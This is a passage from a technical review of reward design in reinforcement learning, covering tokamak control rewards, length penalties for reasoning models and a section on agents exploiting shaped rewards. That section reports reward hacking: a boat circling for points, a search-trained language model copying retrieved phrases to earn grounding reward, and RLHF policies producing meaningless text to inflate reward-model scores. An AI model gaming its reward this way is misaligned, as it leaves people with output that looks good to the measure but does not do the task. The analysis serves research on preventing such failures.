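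Tracey and colleagues warn that a strongly negative α removes the incentive to improve the terms that are already better. The formula also slightly increases the reward when those terms get worse. This may do little harm in a tokamak, where better control of one quantity often helps with the others. In a task where the terms conflict, a product or a true minimum would be safer, since neither falls when a term improves.

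### When tightening the reward helped

The first comparison on TCV used an easy task, in which the policy only had to hold the plasma in its starting shape. In simulation, the average shape error was 0.57 cm with the loose reward and 0.20 cm with the tight one. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap.

The tight setting changed both distances, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. Under the loose setting, any error below 0.5 cm earned the full reward, and the average error ended up close to 0.5 cm. The policy may have stopped improving where the reward stopped increasing.

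Saturation does not fully explain these results. A third version kept the good distance at zero and narrowed the bad distance from 10 cm to 2.5 cm over 6 million updates, so its reward was identical to the tight one for roughly the last 40 per cent of training. Its average error was still 0.49 cm, not significantly better than with the loose reward.

Tracey and colleagues suspect that the critic could not adapt fast enough to the changing reward. The program stored past experience and did not recalculate its rewards, so the critic could be trained on different rewards for the same state. The policy's exploration noise also tends to shrink during training, which would have left less variation to learn from once the reward became harder to earn. These explanations are plausible, but the paper's comparison doesn't test them separately.

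On a harder task, a reward that was tight from the start had the opposite result. The policy had to create a plasma with two X-points and then bring them together to form a "snowflake". The table shows average errors over five runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Training | X-point error | Shape error | Current error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose reward | 0.67 ± 0.49 cm | 1.12 ± 1.46 cm | 0.85 ± 1.71% |
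| Loose reward, then more of the same | 0.54 ± 0.11 cm | 0.72 ± 0.16 cm | 0.50 ± 0.42% |
| Loose reward, then tight X-point term | 0.29 ± 0.03 cm | 0.85 ± 0.10 cm | 0.72 ± 0.62% |
| Tight X-point term from the start | 1.20 ± 1.10 cm | 4.54 ± 3.27 cm | 6.14 ± 4.60% |

When training used the tight X-point term from the start, the policy usually failed to bring the second X-point into position. A misplaced X-point earned almost no reward, which gave the policy little indication of how to improve. The smooth maximum made this worse because the near-zero X-point term dominated the total reward, so progress on the plasma's shape barely changed the total.

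Training with the loose reward first and then tightening it reduced the X-point error by 57 per cent, but the policy had also trained for longer. Compared with a policy given the same extra training on the loose reward, the reduction was 47 per cent, which is a fairer measure of the effect of tightening. The other two errors were slightly higher than that policy's, though the differences were not statistically significant.

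Tracey and colleagues tested the abrupt and gradual changes on different tasks, so these results do not prove that an abrupt change works better. The easy task started at the target, so it did not need a wide reward at the beginning. A gradual schedule on the snowflake task would be a better test.

Another of their tasks shows a limit of smooth reward terms. The policy had to stretch the plasma, move it and then create an active X-point at a set time. The score rose steadily to about 80 out of 100, then stalled until the policy discovered how to create the X-point, which took several days of training. The smooth reward had guided the policy through the earlier skills, but the policy had to find this one by exploration. The researchers shortened training by starting some simulated episodes partway through the task, which gave the policy more attempts at the difficult stage.

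### The DIII-D settings

Subbotin and colleagues trained their DIII-D controllers with SAC and three reward terms, which measure the average distance between the plasma's boundary and its target, the position error of the plasma's magnetic centre, and the position error of the X-point. All three have a good distance of 0 and a bad distance of 8 cm, and a smooth maximum with α = −5 combines them. An episode ends early if the plasma is more than 16 cm from its target, a distance at which a term's value is only 0.006.

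In simulation, the policies collected about 70 to 80 per cent of the maximum return, which would correspond to errors of about 1.1 to 1.7 cm if the three terms were equal. On the real machine, the later controllers generally kept the shape within 1.5 cm and the centre within 1 cm. The X-point was typically off by 0.4 cm horizontally but 4 cm vertically.

Subbotin and colleagues attribute the vertical error to their training, which did not control how current was distributed near the plasma's edge. The position of the X-point depends on that distribution. The 8 cm bad distance is very loose by the standards of Tracey and colleagues, but a tighter reward cannot correct a difference between the simulator and the machine. Subbotin and colleagues did not train with any other reward shape, so their controllers show that these settings can work on a real tokamak, but not that the smooth curve was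 necessary.

### A ramp before the length limit

Language-model training usually limits answer length because long answers take time and memory to generate. The simplest rule stops the model at the limit and treats the unfinished answer as wrong. Answer length therefore has a threshold, like the arm's distance from its target.

A cut-off answer can get a misleading penalty. Suppose the model reasons correctly but is cut off at 20,480 tokens, 200 tokens before it would have reached the right result. The checker finds no final answer and gives the response the same reward as a wrong one, so the update makes the sound reasoning less likely as well as the excessive length.

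*DAPO* describes two remedies. The first, overlong filtering, leaves cut-off answers out of the update. The second, soft overlong punishment, adds a penalty that grows as the answer approaches the limit. In the reported experiments, the limit is 20,480 tokens and the penalty applies over the last 4,096. For an answer of L tokens, the length term is

- 0 if L is at most 16,384;
- (16,384 − L)/4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480;
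- −1 if L is above 20,480.

The program adds this to a correctness reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Length in tokens | Length term | Total if right | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The length term is continuous, but the total reward still jumps at the limit. A right answer that finishes on the last available token earns 0, while one cut off just before its final result earns −2. Without the length term, the rewards would be 1 and −1, also a gap of 2. The term helps by encouraging the model to finish before it gets near the limit.

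The reported scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition show what happened as the researchers added each technique in turn:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Filtering, which ignores cut-off answers without smoothing the reward, added 6 points, and the ramp added 3. The larger gain from filtering supports the idea that the penalties were misleading, but provides little evidence about whether their abruptness was harmful.

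The ramp's contribution is uncertain. The competition has only 30 questions, so 3 points is about one question. Averaging over 32 attempts at each question reduces the effect of randomness in the answers, but not the variation between training runs. The ramp was also added after filtering had already dealt with some of the same problem, so it might have made more difference on its own.

### Keeping the cut-off and changing the optimiser

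Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, kept the plain cut-off but made it much stricter. They wanted to shorten the answers of models that already reasoned at length, without making them less accurate. Any answer longer than 4,000 tokens got a reward of zero, though the 7-billion-weight model they trained averaged 7,747 tokens across five mathematics tests.

With ordinary GRPO, the answers became shorter but accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. Liu and colleagues then divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group, raised the upper clipping limit so that unlikely words could become more probable, and resampled groups whose answers all received the same reward. At the start of training, nearly half of the questions had no rewarded answer in a group of 16, mostly because every answer was too long.

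The average answer length fell by 69 per cent, to 2,405 tokens, while accuracy rose slightly on all five tests, including from 55.40 to 55.62 per cent on AIME 2024. A smaller model with 1.5 billion weights also improved on every test, with answers 77 per cent shorter. So the abrupt penalty didn't prevent either model from learning to reason within the limit.

The method did not always preserve accuracy. When Liu and colleagues applied it to a stronger 8-billion-parameter model with a limit of 6,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.40 to 63.54 per cent. They attribute this to public training questions that were too easy for the model. Combining the largest weight changes from the new model with the original model's weights restored accuracy but made the answers somewhat longer again.

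The study also tested three more elaborate length penalties on the 7-billion-weight model, using the same improved method. One of these replaced the cut-off with a gradual cosine curve. The penalties produced different balances between length and accuracy, but none was clearly better on both. This comparison is the study's most direct evidence that the shape of the penalty mattered less than the optimiser. Training with the plain cut-off took less computation, because the program could stop generating an answer at 4,000 tokens.

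Their explanation of why GRPO failed is less convincing. Before training, they measured an average advantage variance of 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000, and they take the increase as a sign of instability. But once GRPO has divided by the standard deviation, every group with mixed rewards has a variance of 1 and every group with identical rewards has a variance of 0. If they measured the variance after this division, 0.40 would mean that 40 per cent of groups had mixed rewards, and the stricter limit would have given the model more groups to learn from. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch did improve accuracy, by about 3 per cent at a similar answer length, but the reason remains unclear.

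### When neither DAPO remedy helped

He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, tested both of DAPO's remedies on CountDown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They used a model with 3 billion weights and a limit of 3,072 tokens. Neither remedy was effective. Filtering led to the longest answers, probably because cut-off answers were no longer penalized. The ramp led to the shortest, which He and colleagues believe limited the model's exploration.

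Their own method leaves the reward unchanged and gives long answers less weight in the update. They argue that the random variation in an answer's gradient grows roughly in proportion to its length, because each token adds noise. They weight each answer by one divided by its length, then rescale the weights to keep their sum constant. If a group contained one answer of 500 tokens and one of 3,000, the shorter would get 86 per cent of the weight. Combined with dynamic sampling and the higher clipping limit, this method reached 91.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.6 per cent for DAPO.

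He and colleagues describe their gradient estimate as unbiased, which is true if an answer's length is unrelated to the direction of its gradient. A length limit makes the two related. Every cut-off answer has the maximum length, so the method gives these answers the least weight. This makes it a milder form of overlong filtering that keeps some of the penalty for running over, which could explain why it worked better than removing cut-off answers completely.

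The ramp's settings may also explain much of the disagreement with *DAPO*. He and colleagues applied the penalty over 2,048 tokens. If they used the same formula with their limit of 3,072, the penalty began at 1,024 tokens, a third of the way to the limit. They also gave 0 for a wrong answer instead of −1, which doubled the length penalty relative to the difference in reward between right and wrong answers.

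| | *DAPO* | He and colleagues, with the ramp | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | 20,480 tokens | 3,072 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Penalty begins at | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Short wrong answer | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answer on the last allowed token | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the *DAPO* experiments, a right answer of any length always earned more than a wrong one. Under the ramp of He and colleagues, a right answer of 3,072 tokens would earn no more than a short wrong guess, and one of 2,048 tokens would earn only half the full reward. The cut-off used by Liu and colleagues is more abrupt, but it doesn't penalize answers within the limit. A wide ramp with a large penalty can therefore interfere with learning more than a step does. Training on CountDown with a ramp over the last 600 tokens and a maximum penalty of 0.5 would test this explanation.

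The starting models also differed. Liu and colleagues began with models that already solved many of the questions and often used more words than they needed, so the models could usually give a shorter correct solution. The models in the other two studies still had to learn to reason at length, and a penalty on long answers could discourage the exploration they needed. All three studies report that dynamic sampling is valuable, and He and colleagues credit it with raising their method's accuracy from 84.7 to 91.3 per cent. The gains from dynamic sampling in that study and in the *DAPO* experiments are larger than any these studies report from changing the shape of the length penalty.

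### Design choices for a new reward

The width of a smooth term should depend on where the policy starts. For a Gaussian tolerance curve with a value of 0.1 at the margin, the slope at the starting point is greatest when the margin is about 1.5 times the starting distance from the band. An arm that starts 30 cm from the target is 25 cm outside its band, so a margin of 38 cm gives the steepest slope. The reward initially rises by 0.029 per centimetre as the arm approaches the band, compared with 0.018 for a margin of 25 cm and almost zero for a margin of 5 cm.

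The policy can stop improving once the reward saturates. If every position within 5 cm of the target is equally useful, the reward should be flat there, which leaves the arm free to save effort or protect the glass. The tight tokamak terms keep rising all the way to the target, which is the right shape when precision is valuable in itself.

Terms between 0 and 1 are easy to compare, and they help prevent the problem in Meta-World, where tasks with large rewards could dominate a shared critic. The relative size of the terms still needs to be checked. The designer can list a few outcomes in order of preference, calculate the total reward for each and see whether the rewards follow the same order. Comparing a short wrong answer with a long right one would have exposed the tie in the CountDown ramp.

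The best way to combine the terms depends partly on how well the untrained policy performs. A product or a strongly negative α is reasonable when the policy starts close to success on every term, as in the easy tokamak task. When several terms start near zero, an average gives clearer feedback, but the designer has to watch for policies that neglect one condition completely. Putting a floor under the less important terms is a compromise between these approaches.

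Narrowing the band during training can give the policy a wide signal early in training and a precise goal later. The tokamak results support waiting until the policy performs the task reliably and then tightening the reward once. A program that reuses old experience should store the measured errors along with the rewards, so that it can recalculate every reward when the band changes. It should also record how often the policy meets the original threshold, because scores under different bands cannot be compared.

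## Experiments and incidents in which agents exploit shaped rewards

Agents have exploited both smooth rewards and step bonuses, usually by collecting the same reward repeatedly or by collecting it while skipping the part of the task that mattered. Changing the reward's shape would not have prevented these exploits. Shape does have two narrower effects. Partial credit can leave a policy stuck at a half-finished solution, and a reward that levels off reduces how much an agent gains by exploiting a measurement flaw.

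### Three early incidents

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it, and the bicycle rode in large circles around its starting point. If the goal is far away, each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns reward for 60 metres of progress and no penalty for 60 metres of retreat. The reward for progress was smooth, but that did not prevent the exploit. Potential-based shaping would have removed the incentive to circle, as it did in the corridor example.

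Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one toy brick on another. One shaping term rewarded the height of the brick's bottom face, as a sign that the arm had lifted the brick. The arm instead flipped the brick over, which put its bottom face on top. This reward was continuous, but a step bonus for raising the bottom face to a certain height would have had the same flaw if the threshold was lower than the brick's height.

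The best-known case involves step bonuses. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. They assumed that a high score would mean a good race. *Faulty reward functions* reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same targets each time they reappeared, without ever finishing. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, although they were part of the game's own scoring.

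The boat received a fixed reward each time it hit a target, so its reward came in jumps. It could exploit this because the targets reappeared. Na and Lee's milestones for Ant are also step bonuses, but each can be earned only once, so walking in circles would earn no further bonuses.

### Milestones and payments for every step

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found both one-time and repeatable bonuses in reward functions written by a language model. They used PPO to train agents on these functions in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In the DoorKey-8×8 world, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Agents trained only on the reward for reaching the goal succeeded in 2.3 per cent of episodes. When the language model wrote a shaping function in a single attempt, the average success rate rose to 58.3 per cent. The standard deviation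 across ten runs was 47 percentage points, so some functions worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

One of the failed reward functions added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5 per cent of the time. Fifty steps forward add 1 to the reward, which is the most that MiniGrid gives for reaching the goal, and an episode allows several hundred steps.

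Another function combined the two kinds of bonus. It gave 0.2 once for picking up the key, 0.25 once for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Holding the key for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door. In a trial of 500 episodes, the agent succeeded 29 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues then had the language model revise the function three times, using the results of each trial. The final version dropped the reward for holding the key, kept the one-time bonuses and added a penalty for standing still. An agent trained on it for 3,000 episodes succeeded 99 per cent of the time. The longer training probably explains part of that improvement, but the one-time bonuses did not prevent success.

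One-time bonuses can make an agent look more capable than it is, as they did in Na and Lee's version of Mountain Car. But the damage is limited because the agent cannot earn more by repeating the same move.

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect exploited rewards automatically, using a rule that raised an alarm when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20 per cent. It caught real failures, but it also flagged agents that were still learning. In KeyCorridor, another grid world, success rose from 71 to 100 per cent when they turned the rule off, though each figure averages only three runs. The rule was useless on simulated runners because those tasks have no success criterion, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero. The false alarms led the language model to remove reward terms that had been working.

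A general warning may be almost as useful as a specific diagnosis. On DoorKey-8×8, agents reached 68.6 per cent success when the language model was given only the numerical results of each trial, and 87.6 per cent when it was also given a fixed list of common mistakes, which included an instruction not to add per-step bonuses. Adding a diagnosis of the current reward function raised success to 97.6 per cent, but that gain was within the variation between runs.

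### Partial credit that holds a policy back

In the bicycle and boat cases, the wrong behaviour earned the highest shaped reward, but a policy can also get stuck when the right behaviour earns the most. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in language models. Suppose an answer must satisfy two constraints, one easy and one hard. A pass/fail reward gives 1 if the answer meets both and 0 otherwise. A partial-credit reward gives 0.5 for each constraint met, so an answer that meets both still earns the most.

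Their theory covers a single prompt with a fixed set of possible answers. The policy assigns each answer a score, or logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest case, where changing one answer's score has no direct effect on the others, training changes the score of an answer y at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore gain faster than a rare answer that is much better.

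Suppose the policy gives the easy-only answer 40 per cent of the time and the fully correct answer 1 per cent of the time. The other 59 per cent of the time, it gives one of many answers that meet neither constraint.

| | Partial credit | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward V | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Growth in score, easy-only answer | 0.116 | −0.004 |
| Growth in score, fully correct answer | 0.0079 | 0.0099 |

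With partial credit, the score of the easy-only answer grows about 15 times as fast. The score of the fully correct answer also grows, but its probability falls because the easy-only answer takes a larger share of the total. With the pass/fail reward, the fully correct answer gains probability from the start.

Once the easy-only answer has nearly all the probability, the average reward is close to 0.5 and the gradient almost vanishes. The policy can eventually escape, but only by shifting probability to an answer that has become even rarer. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. In their simulations, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled. When they lowered the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the policy moved directly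 to the best one.

In one theory of reward errors, giving a mediocre answer less reward than it deserves is a beneficial error because it speeds up learning. Under the same theory, some errors hardly matter, such as a wrong reward for an answer that the policy almost never gives. Others are harmful even though they fall short of reward hacking. A moderately high reward for a common bad answer can delay learning even if the best answer earns more.

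The delay is "arbitrarily long" in absolute terms, but the guaranteed slowdown is modest in relative terms. If the best answer has initial probability p, training provably takes at most on the order of 1/p without partial credit and at least on the order of 1/p^(14/13) with it. The ratio of these bounds grows as 1/p^(1/13), which is about 2.9 when p is one in a million, ignoring constants. This is a lower bound on the slowdown, so the actual delay could be much longer.

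The proof also assumes exact gradients, which removes the main reason for giving partial credit. With an exact gradient, even an answer with a probability of one in a million contributes to every update. A real training program has to sample that answer before a pass/fail reward provides any information.

### When partial credit helps

Shang and colleagues tested the two rewards by using GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. They took ordinary user requests and added two constraints to each, such as a requirement to start the response with a verb. Every request in a dataset had the same pair of constraints.

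When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the pass/fail reward led it to learn both. When the model initially met them about equally often, either reward generally worked. These experiments are better evidence about practice than the theorem because they used sampled answers and a real network, but they cover only a few pairs of constraints.

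The way GRPO computes advantages may explain how the model gets stuck. Suppose 12 answers in a group of 16 meet only the easy constraint and four meet neither. With partial credit of 0.5 for the easy constraint, each of the 12 has an advantage of 0.58 and each of the four has −1.73. The update reinforces the 12 answers, including whatever they do that breaks the hard constraint. Later, when every answer in the group meets only the easy constraint, they all earn 0.5 and every advantage is zero, so the reward provides no gradient, just as it would without partial credit.

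Whether a pass/fail reward would do better depends on how often the model succeeds completely. If it meets the easy constraint 80 per cent of the time and the hard one 5 per cent of the time, independently, it meets both in 4 per cent of its answers. About 48 per cent of groups of 16 answers then contain a full success, which gives the model plenty to learn from. If it meets the hard constraint only 0.1 per cent of the time, about one group in 79 contains a full success. Partial credit is much more useful in this case, because the model can also learn from groups without a full success.

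The initial rates only partly explain the results. Shang and colleagues also found cases where one constraint was much easier at the start, yet the model quickly learned both with partial credit and failed with pass/fail. According to their theory, this may happen when partly and fully correct answers have enough in common that reinforcing one also raises the score of the other. Learning the partly correct answer can then help the policy reach the fully correct one. If the two conflict, partial credit lengthens the delay and may prevent the policy from ever reaching the best answer. In a program with two unit tests, for example, code that passes the first test might need only a small addition to pass the second, or it might have to be rewritten completely.

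A designer can use partial credit to get the first full successes and then switch to pass/fail. Shang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this worked better than using pass/fail from the start when the initial model almost never succeeded. The designer should wait to switch until full successes appear in most batches. Switching is risky, and Park and colleagues' simulated arm ended with a score of zero whenever they switched it from a dense reward to a sparse one.

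### A search agent with a word-overlap reward

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a more complicated failure. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to answer factual questions by searching a collection of documents. The main reward was F1, the measure of word overlap that Kumar and colleagues also used.

When F1 was the only reward, the model made many more searches than it needed, often with nearly identical queries, and its answers did not improve. Training then collapsed as the gradient and the variety of the model's outputs shrank, and Verma stopped the run after about 600 updates. The model made the extra searches because they carried no penalty and occasionally helped. They were not a way of cheating the F1 score, which depends only on the final answer.

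A pass/fail reward for the final answer would not penalize searches either, so this run is weak evidence against graded rewards. An earlier run with a pass/fail reward reached a plateau after about 2,000 updates, but Verma changed other parts of the training method between the two runs. Verma suggests that a reward with several terms makes collapse less likely because the terms do not all level off at the same time. This is plausible, but repeated runs would be needed to separate the effect from chance.

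Verma's next reward had four more terms. One rewarded grounding, which is how much of the answer appears in the retrieved documents. The other three penalized repeated queries, badly formed commands and the number of searches. The total was a weighted sum, so the model could earn the grounding reward and avoid the penalties even when its answer was wrong.

After 500 updates, an average of 26.8 per cent of the model's answers matched the reference exactly. After 1,000 updates, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9 per cent. After about 1,300, the model began producing excessively long outputs and training collapsed. Doubling the length limit didn't help, and training collapsed again about 100 updates later.

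Accuracy seems to have fallen because the model learned to search once and copy a phrase from the results. Doing so avoids the search penalties and earns most of the grounding reward, whether or not the phrase answers the question. After 1,000 updates, the model was making only about one search per question, and its grounding score was about 88 per cent. Verma instead attributes the fall to the model learning to look busy, with lots of searching and grounded-looking answers.

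### Paying for good behaviour only when the answer is right

Verma's solution was to multiply the extra terms by a gate that depends on F1:

reward = F1 + gate × (other terms), where gate = F1/(1 + e^(−F1)).

The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and about 0.73 when F1 is 1. It works like the multiplied terms in robot rewards. Suppose the other terms add up to 0.6 for a well-behaved model and 0 for a badly behaved one.

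| Answer | Weighted sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, well behaved | 0.60 | 0 |
| Half right, well behaved | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Right, badly behaved | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right, well behaved | 1.60 | 1.44 |

Under the weighted sum, a half-right answer with good behaviour earns more than a right answer with bad behaviour. The gate reverses this order, which is presumably what the designer wants.

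Verma argues that the smooth gate keeps training more stable than a gate that switches abruptly from 0 to 1. An abrupt gate would also prevent the exploit, because it too would make the extra rewards conditional on the answer.

If the penalties are gated on correctness along with the rewards, a wrong answer after 20 searches earns 0, the same as a wrong answer after one, so needless searching goes unpenalized again on the questions the model gets wrong. The designer could avoid this by gating only the grounding reward and applying the penalties to every answer. A model that rarely answers correctly might then learn to stop searching, so the penalties would have to be small.

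Verma reports that a version without the gate performed worse, but the size of the benefit is unclear. The best gated agent averaged 30.8 per cent in one evaluation and 23.1 per cent in another, both with 500 questions per dataset, and Verma has not resolved the difference. Some earlier evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset, so each dataset's score has a margin of error of about 16 points.

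### Limiting how much a flawed score can pay

Smoothing a reward makes it easier for gradient-based training to increase, whether or not the reward measures the right thing. Saturation, where the reward levels off, limits how much the agent gains by pushing the measurement further. A reward can have one property without the other. A single step bonus is not smooth, but it saturates because a measurement far past the threshold earns no more than one just past it. The score from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, is usually graded and has no upper limit.

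Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested several ways of transforming such a score. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on the reward model's scores. Their own method applies a sigmoid to the difference between two scores:

reward = 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))),

where r is the score of the model's answer and r_ref is the score of an answer to the same prompt from a reference model, which is a copy of the model before reinforcement learning. When the program samples several reference answers, it averages the resulting rewards, but one reference worked about as well as ten. The sigmoid is centred because the difference starts near zero, where the curve is steepest.

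Reward models commonly learn from comparisons under the assumption that the probability that people prefer one answer to another is the sigmoid of the first answer's score minus the second's. The transformed reward is therefore the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference.

| Score above the reference | Raw gain | Sigmoid reward | Slope of the sigmoid |
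|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

If the model finds a trick that raises its score from 4 to 6 points above the reference, the raw reward increases by 2 but the sigmoid reward increases by only about 0.016.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, using PPO on roughly 33,000 prompts. Their reward model agreed with human preferences on about 70 per cent of test comparisons, so it made many errors that the trained model could exploit. Another language model then judged the trained model's answers against the starting model's. The win rates in the table are adjusted for answer length, and MT-Bench is a test of conversation scored out of 10.

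| Reward after one pass through the data | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped near the running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Min-max rescaling | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

With the raw score, the reward kept rising while the answers became much worse. One model, asked for help with a presentation on computer chips in aerospace, produced a string of technical and decorative words with almost no meaning. Another, asked to compare the cost of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, wrote at length about Caribbean beaches without giving any prices.

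The program clipped each score to within one standard deviation of the running mean. As the model found ways to raise its scores, the mean rose and the ceiling rose with it, so clipping did not limit the reward the way the sigmoid did. A fixed ceiling on the raw score did reduce hacking, so the moving limits caused the failure, not clipping itself.

Leveling off at high scores doesn't by itself explain how the reward transformations ranked. Min-max rescaling, which maps the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1, is bounded but doesn't level off. It performed almost as well as the sigmoid after one pass through the data, but in a second pass its win rate fell while the sigmoid's stayed high. The logarithm of a sigmoid does level off at high scores, yet it ended slightly below the starting model.

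The sigmoid may reduce hacking partly because it scales down differences in score. Its slope is at most 0.25, so an extra point of raw score adds at most 0.25 to the reward. The training reward also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model's word probabilities, which stays the same size and so becomes relatively stronger. Fu and colleagues found that strengthening this penalty directly also reduced hacking. Training on the raw score multiplied by 0.25 would help separate the effect of scale from the effect of the sigmoid levelling off.

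Their theoretical argument adds little. They prove that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², which is one million with their discount factor of 0.999. A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound, because the variance of a single final reward between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25.

The difference between 0.1 and 70.8 per cent also overstates the practical benefit, because it compares the models at the end of training. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best model saved during a run. A designer who tested regularly could stop the raw-score run before it collapsed, so the sigmoid's main advantage is that it leaves much more time to stop.

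### A sigmoid in the wrong place

One of the alternative curves in the same study resembles a step bonus with a high threshold. If x is the score above the reference, this late, abrupt sigmoid is

reward = 1/(1 + e^(−3(x − 3))).

The shifted sigmoid has a slope of about 0.0004 at x = 0, where training starts, and 0.75 at x = 3. The centred sigmoid's slope at x = 0 is 0.25. The model learned slowly at first, as theory predicts for flat rewards, and began to exploit the reward model after the abrupt rise.

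Where the late sigmoid rises probably contributed to the hacking. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's estimated preference predicted the judged win rate well up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 above the reference, but became unreliable beyond that. The late sigmoid is still below 0.01 at that point, so the model could earn almost all of the available reward only by pushing its score into the unreliable range. The centred sigmoid already gives a reward of 0.8 there, leaving only 0.2 to gain.

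The late sigmoid is both steeper and further to the right, so its failure does not show that steepness causes hacking. It does suggest that a threshold on a learned score should sit within the range where the score still agrees with independent judgements. A designer can estimate this range by having people or a separate model compare answers with different scores, then set the curve to level off where the score stops agreeing with these comparisons.

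### Why the benefit was smaller under GRPO

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second dataset with four base models. With PPO, three models exploited the raw score and deteriorated. The sigmoid largely prevented this. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved steadily with either reward.

With GRPO, Llama3.1-8B's win rate under the raw score fell from about 68 to 52 per cent as the reward kept rising. Under the sigmoid, the win rate also fell while the reward rose, but it ended higher, at about 62 per cent. Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better with the raw score, finishing at 84 per cent compared with 81 per cent with the sigmoid.

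Fu and colleagues think the sigmoid works mainly by stabilising the critic, and they take its smaller benefit under GRPO, which has no critic, as support. This explanation is reasonable, because large rewards can make a critic's predictions erratic. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation also undoes much of the saturation, which could explain the smaller benefit too.

Suppose five answers to a prompt score 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 points above the reference. The sigmoid compresses their rewards into a range of less than 0.02.

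| Score above the reference | Sigmoid reward | GRPO advantage, raw score | GRPO advantage, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | −1.41 | −1.71 |
| 4.5 | 0.989 | −0.71 | −0.46 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 5.5 | 0.996 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 1.41 | 1.07 |

After the division, the highest-scoring answer still has an advantage of 1.07, about three quarters of what it would have with the raw score. The policy therefore still gets a strong push towards higher scores, even though the reward has almost levelled off. Training with GRPO but without the division would show whether the division or the missing critic is responsible. If it is the division, the sigmoid should become much more effective once the division is removed.
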